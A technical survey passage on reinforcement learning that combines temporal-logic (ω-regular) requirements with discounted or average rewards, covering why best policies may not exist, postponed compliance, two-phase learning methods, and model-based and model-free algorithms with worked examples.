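Palasamudram and colleagues found something similar with a different method. Their algorithm runs in stages. It assumes that the smallest transition probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and tightens its error limits as it goes. With probability 1, there is a stage after which every policy it returns is optimal. On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policies typically reached their final quality in the second stage, so real differences between policies seem to be much larger than the worst-case bound suggests. A designer could presumably raise f and ζ in stages too, but would still not know when they were large enough.

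This evidence is weaker for the cases where strict priority matters most. In the robot and virus models, chance events have a probability of 0.5, so the competing policies differ by large amounts. An environment with a one-in-a-thousand accident would be a harder test. None of the experiments had more than three strict levels, since the seven bridges all had the same weight. Hahn and colleagues could also tell when a setting had failed by checking each learned policy against the true model, which a designer training a robot in an unknown environment cannot do.

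Bozkurt and colleagues avoid weights by keeping a separate table of estimates for each objective. In each state, their algorithm first finds the actions whose estimated safety is within a tolerance τ of the best. Among those, it keeps the ones within a second tolerance of the best estimate for the other temporal requirement. On the grid with cell d, the robot learned to go between the traps after about 131,000 episodes.

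The tolerances solve the problem of near-ties, but they must be larger than the estimation errors and smaller than any real difference. The proof requires only that they be "sufficiently small", which raises the same problem as the unknown p_min. In the experiment they fell gradually from 0.5 to 0.05, so even at the end, an action that lowered the probability of safety by 0.04 would have counted as tied with the safest one. Hahn and colleagues add that separate tables cannot handle several general temporal requirements, because the agent may need extra memory to alternate between them. In their own method, the tracker supplies that memory.

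## Why a best policy may not exist when a reward ranks below a requirement

When all the objectives are temporal requirements, some positional policy on a suitable product is always best, but a best policy may not exist if the lowest-ranked objective is a reward. Suppose the owner of the patrol robot ranks the patrol first and low energy use second, and discounts later energy use. A parked robot uses no energy, so waiting an hour before the first round is better than starting at once, and waiting two hours is better still. The robot patrols forever after each of these waits, so the policies tie on the first objective, and each is worse than one that waits longer.

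### The two-step method for safety

The agent gains no such advantage by waiting when the top requirement is a safety requirement that it can surely meet. A designer who knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, can first remove everything unsafe from the product. The designer does this with the same deletion procedure as in the search for accepting end components, but starts from the states in which the requirement has failed. The agent then maximises its reward in the remaining part of the product.

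No policy in the remaining MDP can violate the requirement. Deleting the actions also doesn't rule out any policy that meets the requirement, because taking a deleted action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does next. The remaining MDP is an ordinary finite MDP with rewards, so it has a best positional policy under both discounted and average reward.

In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) used this method for a robot that shares a grid with a second, hostile robot and must never collide with it. The first robot received a reward of 1 whenever the two stood diagonal to each other, but it could learn this only by trial. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total discounted reward from a position k moves away from a diagonal one is at most 10 · 0.9ᵏ. On a 4 × 4 grid, where k is never more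 than 3, the learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, which equal these limits for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Wen and colleagues then added a liveness requirement. The robot also had to visit two opposite corners infinitely often, provided that the other robot did the same with the remaining two. It could have earned almost the same reward by following its earlier policy for long enough before turning to the corners. The learned values were lower because the first step had removed good policies along with bad ones. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) likewise state in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* that a designer can separate the two steps completely for safety, but not for ω-regular requirements in general.

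### A bound that no policy reaches

Hahn and colleagues give a small example of the problem. At each step an agent writes either a, which earns a reward of 1, or b, which earns 0. Its first priority is to write b infinitely often, and its second is to maximize discounted reward.

Deleting harmful actions does not help here. Writing a is harmless at every step, because the agent can still write infinitely many b's afterwards, so the first step removes no action. In the second step, writing a forever earns the most, but it violates the requirement. Deletion only guarantees that the agent *can* still meet the requirement, and with a liveness requirement the agent can keep that option open forever without using it.

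Writing a forever would earn 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ), so no policy earns more than that. An agent that writes a for n steps and b from then on meets the requirement and earns

(1 − λⁿ) / (1 − λ),

which approaches the bound as n grows. At λ = 0.99 the bound is 100. The agent comes within 1 of it by writing a for 459 steps, within 0.1 after 688 steps and within 0.01 after 917.

No policy that meets the requirement reaches the bound. Any policy that writes b infinitely often with probability 1 must write b at some step n with positive probability q. That step alone lowers its expected reward by q · λⁿ⁻¹, so the total stays below 1/(1 − λ). This holds even for policies that randomize or have unlimited memory. The goal of learning algorithms for this combination is therefore a policy within some ε of the bound.

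A requirement to do something just once is enough to cause the problem. Wen and colleagues describe an agent that earns 10 for each step it begins in one state but must eventually visit another, unrewarded state. They conclude that the best policy needs infinite memory. The argument above gives the stronger result that no best policy exists under the discounted reward they use, because the agent can improve any plan by making the visit one step later.

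### Average reward and unlimited memory

Under average reward, a best policy can exist but require infinite memory. In an example from Kazemi and colleagues, an agent moves between a rewarded state and a required state. It earns 1 for each step it stays in the rewarded state and 0 otherwise, and it must visit the required state infinitely often.

If the agent stays for k rewarded steps, goes to the required state and comes straight back, each cycle takes k + 2 steps and the average reward is k/(k + 2). That is 0.83 for k = 10 and 0.98 for k = 98. A finite-memory policy that keeps returning to the required state spends a fixed positive share f of its steps there in the long run, so its average reward is at most 1 − f and never reaches 1.

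The agent can instead stay for one rewarded step in the first cycle, two in the second, and so on. After n cycles its average reward is (n + 1)/(n + 5), which tends to 1. It still visits the required state infinitely often, so this policy meets the requirement and achieves the highest possible average reward. But the agent has to keep track of how long the current cycle should be, and that number grows without limit.

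The visits can be much rarer than this. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, note that losses at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have no effect on the long-run average. An agent on that schedule would make about 20 visits in its first million steps.

The total loss is still infinite, and a different measure of reward would capture it. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, compare average reward with an "energy" condition, under which a running total that starts from some credit must never fall below zero. Measured against a target of 1 per step, each round trip in the example loses 2 units, so a credit of 100 allows only 50 trips. Finite memory is always enough for energy conditions, whereas an average-reward target combined with an ω-regular requirement can need infinite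 memory. Chatterjee and Doyen also prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some policy achieves such an average-reward combination with probability 1.

A designer can check for the problem in advance by trying every positional policy, since there are only finitely many. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (2010) proves that, within an end component, if some deterministic finite-memory policy is best for average reward under such a requirement, then some positional policy is too. In the two-state example, every positional policy that keeps returning to the required state earns 0, so none is best.

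The agent doesn't need memory if it only has to achieve slightly less than the optimum. Dantam and Mayr prove that in any MDP, a randomized memoryless policy is enough when the average only has to be strictly above a threshold. In the example, if the agent leaves the rewarded state with probability p at each step and always comes straight back, its average is (1 − p)/(1 + p), so p = 0.005 gives just over 0.99.

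### Postponed compliance

Both examples use what Kazemi and colleagues call an "absolute liveness" specification. It rules out no finite stretch of behaviour, and a run that satisfies it still does after any finite sequence of steps is added in front. Ordinary liveness requires only the first property. For example, "A now, or B eventually" is a liveness requirement, but a run that satisfies it only by starting in A can fail it if a step is added in front.

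Under an absolute liveness requirement, a reward-seeking agent can postpone compliance for any finite number of steps and still meet the specification. An agent that writes *a* for a million steps and then switches to *b* is doing what the designer asked for, in the order of priority the designer chose, rather than exploiting a fault in the learning algorithm.

This weakens two uses that Hahn and colleagues suggest for combining requirements with rewards. In the first, a boat-racing game rewards hitting targets but doesn't directly reward finishing, so they propose adding the requirement that the boat eventually finish. But if the targets keep giving rewards, the boat can keep hitting them for any finite time before it finishes. The second is a "Ulysses contract", in which an agent binds itself in advance against later temptation, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A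 requirement to do something infinitely often binds the agent in the long run, but it allows any finite amount of giving in.

An agent that replans at every step may never meet the requirement. After 459 a's, the agent in the writing example faces the same choice, requirement and discounted future as at the start. Each new near-best plan can therefore begin with another 459 a's, in which case the agent never writes b. The near-optimal policy meets the requirement only if the agent carries out its planned switch to b.

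### Three repairs and their costs

A designer who wants compliance sooner has to change the specification. The table shows three kinds of change applied to the two examples. "Comply" means writing b in the discounted example and being in the required state in the average-reward example.

| Added rule | Discounted reward, λ = 0.99 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100, never reached | 1, with unlimited memory |
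| never take the rewarded action | 0 | 0 |
| comply at least once every 10 steps | 90.4 | 0.8 |
| comply at least once every 100 steps | 99.4 | 0.98 |
| comply in at least 1% of steps in the long run | 100, never reached | 0.99, with unlimited memory |

The designer can replace the requirement with a safety condition, forbidding actions until every remaining policy meets the requirement. The two-step method then works again, but in these examples the agent loses its entire reward. Křetínský and colleagues warn that reducing general requirements to safety conditions can leave an agent arbitrarily far from the best value. Wen and colleagues measured the loss on a 3 × 3 grid, where one robot had to avoid another and keep visiting either of two corners. With a restriction that used no memory, it earned 5.74 out of a possible 10.

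A deadline is a safety condition with a counter, since a missed deadline can be detected at a definite step. The agent gives up much less reward under a deadline, and a best policy exists, which is to comply at the last permitted moment each time. When Wen and colleagues gave their robot a limit of 4 moves between corner visits, it earned 8.09, and with a limit of 20 it earned 9.86. The counter enlarges the state space, and learning time rose from 10 seconds to 276.

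A repeated deadline can make a requirement impossible to meet when moves fail at random. In the corridor world, where each move fails with probability 0.1, suppose the robot now has to visit both rooms within every 100 steps. A hundred failures in a row are extremely unlikely, but over an infinite run they happen with probability 1, so every policy meets the new requirement with probability 0. All policies then tie on the top priority and only the reward separates them, so a robot rewarded for saving energy stays parked.

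Influencing the agent's choices, instead of the outcome, avoids this problem. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) corrects a trained policy while it runs. Each time the agent passes up a required action, the method adds a fixed amount γ to that action's weight. Once the agent takes the action, the method resets its count of missed opportunities. It also drops any action whose resulting probability is at or below a threshold θ.

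With γ = 0.001 and θ = 0.1, an agent that almost always writes a will write only a for about the first 110 steps, because b stays below the threshold. The probability of b is about 17% after 200 a's in a row and reaches 1 after about 9,000. Anand and colleagues prove that if the agent can meet the requirement from every state, small enough parameters keep the discounted reward within any chosen ε of the original policy's. A smaller γ protects more of the reward by making compliance rarer, so the designer still has to choose how long a delay to accept.

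**Minimum visiting frequencies.** The discounted example still has no best policy if the agent must comply in at least 1% of its steps. This rule applies only to the long run and sets no deadline, so the agent can write *a* for any finite number of steps and catch up later.

In the average-reward example, the rule stops the visits from becoming rarer but reduces the reward by 1%. The agent can still gain by grouping its visits. Taking one required step in every 100 gives an average reward of 0.98, because each round trip includes two unrewarded moves. Taking ten required steps together in every 1,000 gives 0.989, and ever longer blocks approach 0.99, so the best policy again needs unlimited memory.

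If the frequency only has to hold on average over many runs, a policy can also meet it by mixing runs that behave differently. Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues (2023), in *MULTIGAIN 2.0*, describe an agent on a 3 × 3 grid that earns a reward for putting out recurring fires and has to spend at least 25% of its time at home. The policy their tool computed settles at random into one of two separate loops. The frequencies are correct across all runs, although no single run keeps moving between the two loops.

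Restricting the set of policies closes these loopholes. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021) uses integer programming to search only for deterministic policies that always settle into one recurring set of states. The tool of Bals and colleagues can do a similar search but adds a reward. The designer can also give the tool a number N, the longest acceptable average time between visits to an accepting state. The tool then computes how far the reward and frequency targets have to drop before a finite-memory policy can meet them. In the two-state example with N = 100, a simple policy that visits the accepting state once every 100 steps meets the targets once the reward target is lowered from 1 to 0.98.

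## Learning a discounted reward under a temporal requirement

When a requirement takes priority over a discounted reward, there may be no optimal policy, so a learning algorithm can only aim to come within ε of the optimal value. In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, Hahn and colleagues give a format for stating both objectives and an algorithm that learns a policy for them by trial and error.

### One machine for both objectives

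An ω-regular reward machine is a Büchi automaton whose transitions also carry rewards. If we ignore which transitions are accepting, it is an ordinary reward machine.

The product of an MDP with such a machine has both rewards and accepting transitions. P is the highest probability with which a policy can satisfy the temporal requirement. The value V of the combined objective is the least upper bound on the discounted reward of the policies that achieve P.

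Hahn and colleagues illustrate the format with a robot that must keep bringing mail and coffee to an office. It may fetch them in either order but should preferably get the mail first, so that the coffee doesn't go cold. A machine for this task could have four states, in which the robot carries nothing, only mail, only coffee, or both. Picking up mail while carrying nothing earns a reward of 1, and the only accepting transition is the delivery that returns the robot to carrying nothing.

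A Büchi automaton alone can't express this preference. If it accepts both orders, they count as equally good, and if it accepts only one, a single delivery in the wrong order might make the whole run fail. With only a reward machine, the robot can be rewarded for the right order, but it may then risk a breakdown to shorten its rounds, as in the office patrol.

### Solving a known MDP

An invented example shows how to compute a near-best policy when the MDP is known. A robot chooses once between two buildings. At every later step it either works or recharges, and it must recharge infinitely often. Each step of work earns a reward of 1 in the left building and 0.8 in the right one, while recharging earns nothing. The right charger never fails. The left charger is faulty with probability 0.1, and a faulty charger stops working permanently after 20 uses. Entering a building counts as a step of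 work. With a discount factor λ of 0.99, working forever therefore gives a total discounted reward of 100 on the left and 80 on the right.

The method of Hahn and colleagues has four steps:

1. Compute the highest satisfaction probability from each state, and after each action, with the deletion procedure and linear program for a single requirement. Here it is 0.9 after entering the left building and 1 after entering the right one.
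2. Delete every action that lowers the probability, and then every state with no actions left. The robot can no longer go left.
3. Find the policy with the highest discounted reward in what remains. In the example, this policy goes right and works forever, for a reward of 80.
4. Follow that policy for a while, and then switch to one that pursues the requirement.

The third step is another linear program. It has a variable v(s) for each remaining state and demands, for every remaining action a,

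v(s) ≥ Σ T(s, a)(s′) · (ρ(s, a, s′) + λ · v(s′)).

In words, each state's value must be at least that of any action available in it. Minimising the sum of the v(s) lowers each value to that of the best action.

Without the fourth step, the robot would never recharge. If it works for 437 steps and then only recharges, its reward is within 1 of the bound of 80. Alternatively, it can switch to recharging with a small probability after every step, which earns about 79.2 if the probability is 1 in 10,000.

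Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) had earlier treated requirements that a policy must meet almost surely, in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*. They use a mixed integer linear program with one set of variables for the discounted reward, another for the LTL formula, and binary variables that force both sets to describe the same policy. In the worst case, this program is much harder to solve than the linear programs of Hahn and colleagues. It gives a single policy for both objectives and can include minimum values for other rewards. That policy can be optimal only within a limited class of policies, because some of these problems have no best policy overall.

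### Learning in two phases

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner can't delete actions in this way, and Q-learning needs a single number to maximise. Hahn and colleagues provide one by making two copies of the product, a reward copy and a requirement copy:

1. Every run starts in the reward copy, where the agent receives the rewards on the machine's transitions.
2. At each step in the reward copy, the run stays there with probability λ. With probability 1 − λ it moves to the requirement copy, and it never moves back.
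3. In the requirement copy, the ordinary rewards stop. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, as in the translation for a single requirement, and the agent then receives a large payment f.
4. The agent maximises the undiscounted sum of everything it receives.

The random move does the work of the discount factor. The agent collects the first reward for certain, the second with probability λ, the third with probability λ² and so on, so the expected sum from the reward copy equals the discounted reward. (The paper's formal definition prints the probabilities of staying and moving the other way round, which would make the discount factor 1 − λ. Its figure has them as described here.)

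The random move also discourages actions that make the robot less likely to meet the requirement. Because the move can happen at any step, such an action lowers the expected reward from then on.

Unlike the original problem, this new MDP has an optimal positional policy. In the example, the robot enters the right building, works while it is in the reward copy, and recharges in the requirement copy. Ordinary Q-learning can find this policy.

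After training, the designer decides how long the robot follows the policy from the reward copy before it switches. To keep the contribution of later rewards below 1, the robot again needs to follow that policy for 437 steps. Switching at random with probability 1 − λ, as in training, would in effect discount the reward twice, so the robot would earn only about 40 instead of nearly 80.

### Choosing f and then ζ

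Hahn and colleagues prove that for every ε between 0 and 1 there is a value f* such that, for every f ≥ f*, the best expected total in the new MDP lies between V + f · P and V + f · P + ε if ζ is close enough to 1.

The proof first compares policies on the requirement. A policy that is best for the requirement has the same overall chance P of meeting it, whenever the move to the requirement copy comes. A positional policy that isn't best has a lower chance from some step on. There are finitely many positional policies, so those that fall short have a highest success probability p*, which is below P. Choosing one of them costs the agent at least f · (P − p*). It gains at most d, the largest difference in discounted reward between any two policies. The payment is therefore large enough if

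f > d / (P − p*).

The published bound is d / (γ · (P − p*)) + 1, with a factor γ that the paper doesn't define.

In the example, d is 100 and P − p* is 0.1, so the bound without γ is 1,001. A much smaller f is enough, because the left building yields only 20 more reward than the right one. With ζ close to 1, the totals are about 100 + 0.9f for the left and 80 + f for the right, so the robot goes right if f is above 200. With λ = 0.999, the rewards are ten times as large, so f would have to exceed 2,000.

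So f depends on the environment, just as the weights for several requirements do. In the office patrol with its invented round lengths, f would have to exceed 17 at λ = 0.99, the same value the designer would have needed for the breakdown penalty. The advantage of f is that the designer doesn't have to work out which events to penalize, because the automaton covers every way of failing.

The designer chooses f before ζ because f multiplies any error in the estimated satisfaction probability. In the earlier choice between a northern and a southern route, the northern route's estimate was 0.002 too high at ζ = 0.99. With f = 250, this error adds 0.5 to the northern route's score, so the agent would pick that route even if the southern one earned 0.4 more discounted reward. Once f is fixed, the designer can raise ζ until the error is too small to change the agent's choice.

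As with a single requirement, any ζ between 0 and 1 is correct if some policy meets the requirement with probability 1, but a lower ζ then requires a larger f. A robot can use a faulty charger 20 times in the requirement copy, and may receive the reward for the requirement before the charger fails. f must exceed 200/ζ²⁰ to keep the robot out of the left building, which is about 245 at ζ = 0.99 and about 210 million at ζ = 0.5.

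### Nine case studies

Hahn and colleagues implemented the method in Mungojerrie and tested it with Q-learning, using λ = 0.99 throughout.

| Case study | Purpose of the reward | Product states | f | ζ | Episodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest path | prefer low cost to a short path | 6 | 10 | 0.99 | 3,000 | 0.56 |
| Promises | pay in advance for a later duty | 16 | 10 | 0.99 | 3,000 | 0.71 |
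| Robot, 4 × 4 | add a reward to an earlier test | 64 | 10 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Virus | add a reward to an earlier test | 859 | 10 | 0.95 | 150,000 | 61.28 |
| Arbitration protocol | measure time spent negotiating | 169 | 10 | 0.99 | 175,000 | 45.38 |
| Two components | prefer one way of complying | 6 | 500 | 0.99 | 30,000 | 4.80 |
| Office patrol | pay for each round | 876 | 10 | 0.5 | 350,000 | 165.05 |
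| Mail and coffee | prefer mail first | 1,248 | 100 | 0 | 200,000 | 77.27 |
| Mail and coffee, with wire | prefer mail first | 1,254 | 100 | 0 | 250,000 | 111.01 |

After training, the values of the learned policies matched those from the linear programs for a known MDP. In the office patrol, the robot learned the long route that avoids the wire.

In the three office examples, the agent needed long sequences of actions to find a good policy. Hahn and colleagues therefore set its initial estimates high, at 7 or 100, so that it would favour actions it had not yet tried. The number of states was again a poor guide to difficulty. The example with two components took ten times as many episodes as the cheapest-path example, although both have only six states.

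The experiments used looser settings than the theory suggests. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100 after discounting at λ = 0.99, so a bonus of 10 can enforce strict priority only when rewards are small or rare, or when policies that neglect the requirement gain little extra reward. The last two examples used ζ = 0, outside the range the theorem covers. With this setting, the first accepting transition in the requirement copy always ends the run, so training rewards the robot for one more delivery and never tests whether it can keep delivering. The comparison with the linear programs shows that these choices did no harm here, but it requires the true model.

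A designer without the true model would need a guarantee based on samples. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) derives how many samples are needed when the requirement is to visit certain states infinitely often. The learner can try any action in any state of a simulator. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs about 1/p + B/ε² samples for each state-action pair, where p is a lower bound on certain nonzero transition probabilities and B is an upper bound on the expected time before a run settles into its long-run behaviour. The learner needs both bounds in advance.

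Wagner and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid the 1/p term, even with a single requirement and no reward, because rare transitions take that many samples to notice. Adding a lower-priority reward leaves the problem at least as hard, because the reward could be zero everywhere.

### Rewards that discourage postponement

The policy that works for 437 steps before its first recharge is near-optimal, but few designers would want it. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which the reward removes the incentive to wait. A robot has to keep visiting a clean laboratory and a dirty one. After passing through the dirty area, it must pay for decontamination before it may re-enter the clean laboratory. It earns a reward whenever it reaches the dirty laboratory from the clean one, and this reward is larger than the fee at either of the two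 decontamination stations.

The reward keeps the robot from putting off its rounds. The requirement already forces it to visit both laboratories, but if it only paid fees, it would keep delaying, like the patrol robot that waits to save energy. With the reward, each round earns more than its fees, so waiting lowers the discounted return. The mail-and-coffee machine works in the same way, since the robot can't earn another 1 until it has made a delivery. This remedy isn't available when the net reward for complying has to be negative.

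The paper's main idea is to let an agent collect rewards in return for promises about its future behaviour. Each promise is an ω-regular requirement, and breaking one gives the agent the worst possible payoff, regardless of the rewards it has collected. The method combines all the promises into one good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton and then applies the two-phase algorithm, which took 20 minutes to learn a policy for the laboratory robot.

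Building this automaton can take exponential time, so Hahn and colleagues tested the construction on 10,000 random LTL formulas. It finished within ten minutes for 99.47% of them. The automata averaged about 48,000 states before simplification and seven after.

### Safety first, then a requirement, then reward

Bozkurt and colleagues had already combined temporal requirements with a discounted reward in 2021, in the algorithm that keeps separate tables of estimates. It ranks a safety requirement first, a general LTL formula second and the reward third. Hahn and colleagues describe their work as the first to combine general ω-regular requirements with discounted rewards in model-free learning, and mention the 2021 paper only for combining safety with rewards. This understates what the 2021 algorithm can do, because it handles any LTL formula ranked above a reward if the safety requirement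 is one that every run meets.

The algorithm learns the tables for safety and for the formula with Q-learning and uses them to rule out all but the near-best actions. The rewards for the formula come from the translation with two discount factors, now set by a single parameter r to 1 − r in accepting states and 1 − r² elsewhere. As r shrinks, so does the ratio of the two discount rates, r²/r, as the 2019 proof requires.

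With probability 1 − v, the agent takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward, and with probability v it takes a random remaining action. The random actions make it satisfy the formula, because every remaining action keeps the best satisfaction probability achievable and an agent that keeps trying all of them can't avoid the accepting states forever.

These random actions reduce the reward somewhat, so the estimates for the third table must account for them. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore use SARSA, an algorithm related to Q-learning. SARSA updates its estimates with the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning updates them as if the agent will always take the best action. They prove that, with small enough parameters, the whole procedure converges to a policy that is as safe as possible, meets the formula with the highest probability possible among the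 safest policies, and comes within any chosen distance of the best reward.

In the example with two buildings, v = 0.025 gives a reward of just over 79, and the robot recharges about once every 80 steps for as long as it runs. With the two-phase method, the robot earns the same reward by working for 437 steps and then only recharging. The policy with random actions needs no planned switch, so it also avoids the problem of an agent that keeps replanning and never complies.

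However, compliance that depends on random actions can be extremely rare when it requires several steps in a direction that the reward discourages. Suppose the charger is five cells away from where the robot earns its reward, each random action is one of four moves, and v is 0.05. After one random step towards the charger, the robot usually turns back, so it needs about five correct random moves in a row to get there. This happens roughly once in three billion attempts, yet the robot would still recharge infinitely often with probability 1.

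Bozkurt and colleagues also added a reward to the grid with the two traps. One right-hand corner cell gave a reward of 1 per step, and the cell that the robot had to keep visiting was two cells away. Each training episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the discount factor for the reward was 0.99. The robot learned to head for the reward cell once it was past the traps, and to take a random action with probability 0.05 in six cells around the reward cell and the required cell. Its discounted reward from the reward cell onwards was about 85, against a maximum of about 88.

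## Learning a long-run average reward under a temporal requirement

The algorithms for discounted reward train in episodes and need the robot to be reset to its starting point after each one. This is easy in a simulator, but a robot that learns on the job, or a controller that runs a chemical plant, may have to learn from a single run without resets.

### Why a single run calls for average reward

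*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses the fact that if a process jumps back to its start with probability 1 − λ after every step, its average reward is exactly 1 − λ times the original process's discounted reward with discount factor λ. An agent with λ = 0.99 therefore plans as if its world restarted every 100 steps on average.

If the environment never resets, average reward is the more direct measure. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) recommends it for tasks in which the best policy keeps cycling through the same states, such as patrolling. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) uses it for agents that never stop learning, because it emphasises long-term performance. A designer could instead push λ towards 1, but Kazemi and colleagues point out that this makes learning slow and unstable.

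Without discounting, the sum of future rewards grows without limit, so Q-learning needs a change. An early algorithm, Schwartz's R-learning, measures each reward against the current estimate of the average. Kazemi and colleagues use a newer relative, Differential Q-learning. After action a in state s brings reward r and leads to s′, it computes the error

δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

where r̄ is the estimated average reward and the maximum runs over the actions in s′. It then raises Q(s, a) by αδ and r̄ by ηαδ, for small positive numbers α and η. If the average so far is 0.8, a reward of 1 counts as a gain of only 0.2.

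An agent learning from a single run also cannot restart after an irreversible move. Suppose two one-way doors lead to rooms where the agent earns 0.5 and 1 per step, and it has seen neither room. Whichever door it takes, it can never compare the two, so no algorithm can guarantee that it ends up in the better room. The convergence proof for Differential Q-learning therefore assumes that the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other. The whole MDP is then a single end component. The office with the dangling wire is not communicating, because the robot cannot recover once it is wrecked.

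### Estimate, exploit, then serve the requirement

Křetínský and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and has a lower bound π_min on their probabilities. The agent has to learn the probabilities and the rewards while it runs. The requirement is a parity condition. Each state has a whole number as its priority, and a run meets the requirement if the lowest priority it visits infinitely often is even. Every ω-regular requirement can take this form on a suitable product.

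Because the agent knows which transitions are possible, it can, before its first step, remove every state from which it cannot meet the requirement, so exploration never leads to a violation.

In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Only action a can lead to a state that the agent must visit infinitely often. Action b earns more if an unknown probability x is greater than another unknown probability y. The agent proceeds as follows:

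1. It tries both actions n times and estimates x and y.
2. If the estimates favour b, it takes b for K steps.
3. It takes a once and returns to step 2.

The agent takes action a infinitely often, and each time it has the same positive chance of reaching the required state, so it reaches that state infinitely often with probability 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each a takes one step, these interruptions lower the average reward by at most 0.01 when K = 99.

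In larger MDPs, the agent explores at random, computes the best policy for the MDP it has estimated, and follows that policy for long stretches. Between stretches, it takes as many random steps as there are states. These steps help satisfy the requirement, but perhaps very rarely. With 10 states, two actions and π_min = 0.1, the proof guarantees only a chance of (0.1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion, that a given series of random steps includes a particular action in a particular state.

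The sample bounds are just as pessimistic. For S states, the best policy for the estimated MDP is within ε of the true optimum if no estimated probability is off by more than ε · π_min/(24S). With three states, two actions and ε = π_min = 0.1, the largest allowed error is about 0.00014. According to the proof's formula, about 210 million samples of every action in every state are enough to reach this accuracy with probability 0.99. The paper has no experiments showing how many samples an agent needs in practice.

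### Two guarantees and their limits

For an MDP that is a single end component, Křetínský and colleagues prove two results, for any ε and γ between 0 and 1:

- An agent with finite memory can meet the requirement almost surely and, with probability at least 1 − γ, earn an average reward within ε of the best that is compatible with meeting it almost surely.
- An agent with infinite memory can meet the requirement surely and, with probability at least 1 − γ, earn an average reward within ε of the best that is compatible with meeting it surely. (This assumes that the agent can meet the requirement surely from every state.)

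A made-up example of a courier robot shows why the sure guarantee requires infinite memory. The robot can stay at the depot, which earns nothing, or make a trip, which earns 1 and ends in a delivery with probability 1/2. It must either deliver infinitely often or eventually stay at the depot forever. If it keeps making trips forever, it meets the requirement almost surely but not surely, because it is possible that every trip fails.

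The robot can divide its trips into batches and retire to the depot for good after any batch without a delivery. If every batch has 10 trips, such a batch eventually occurs with probability 1, and the average reward is 0. If the batches have 10, 11, 12 trips and so on, the probability that the robot ever retires is less than 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + … = 1/2⁹, or about 0.2%. If it never retires, its average reward is 1. The robot has to count ever longer batches, so no finite memory is enough.

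The courier example also shows why γ cannot be 0. To meet the requirement surely, the robot must retire after some finite number of failures if every trip fails. That many failures in a row has positive probability, so with positive probability the robot ends up earning nothing.

An almost-sure requirement creates a different obstacle. Křetínský and colleagues describe an MDP with two regions separated by a state that the agent may visit only finitely often. The agent can cross between the regions to compare them, but it must eventually settle in one after seeing only finitely many transitions, which may be unrepresentative. However much memory it has, the agent therefore cannot be certain of a near-best reward, nor can it be exactly optimal with high probability, because the regions may be too close in value to tell apart.

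Infinite memory does help if nothing forces the agent to settle. Suppose the lowest priority in the whole component is even, as it is when the agent only has to keep visiting a state. The agent can then alternate forever between learning and exploiting, in ever longer phases. Its estimates keep improving, and with probability 1 it meets the requirement and earns the best possible average reward.

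In an MDP with several end components, the guarantees apply only to the component in which the agent ends up. Křetínský and colleagues leave open which component it should enter, which is the same problem as with the two doors. They also leave open whether a model-free algorithm, which doesn't estimate the transition probabilities, could match their guarantees.

### Absolute liveness

Kazemi and colleagues give a model-free method that assumes the environment is communicating and the requirement is an absolute liveness requirement. It needs neither a map nor a bound on the probabilities. *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, treated a single requirement, and the 2026 paper added a lower-priority reward.

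Adding finitely many steps to the front of a satisfying run never breaks such a requirement, which is why the earlier agents could postpone compliance. For a satisfiable LTL formula φ, this means φ is equivalent to F φ. "Eventually A" (F A), "infinitely often A" (GF A) and "from some point on always A" (FG A) all qualify. Two such requirements joined with "or" also qualify, as do two joined with "and" if some run satisfies both. The requirement that the patrol robot keep visiting all four rooms therefore qualifies.

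Absolute liveness requirements suit a single endless run because no early mistake can violate them. Average reward is also unaffected by the beginning of a run. In a communicating MDP, the maximum probability of satisfying an absolute liveness requirement is always 0 or 1. If the product has an accepting end component, the agent can eventually reach it with probability 1.

This removes the flaw in rewarding every accepting transition, because a communicating MDP has no permanent breakdowns like the one the patrol robot risked. A policy that earns a positive average reward from every state keeps taking accepting transitions, which is enough to satisfy the requirement.

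### Penalised resets

Some states of the product can be unreachable from others even when every state of the environment can be reached from every other. Suppose the robot must eventually either stay in room A for good or stay out of it for good (FG A ∨ FG ¬A). The automaton has one branch for each option, and once the robot jumps into one branch, it can never reach the other. It could try again if training restarted, but not within a single run.

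Kazemi and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra action that returns the automaton to its initial state without moving the robot. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, a negative reward c for each reset, and 0 for everything else.

The resets make the product connected again. Because the environment is communicating, the agent can return it to its initial state from any product state and then reset the automaton. From there, the agent can reach every state that it could reach at the start. A finite number of resets is acceptable because if the steps after the last reset satisfy an absolute liveness requirement, the whole run does too.

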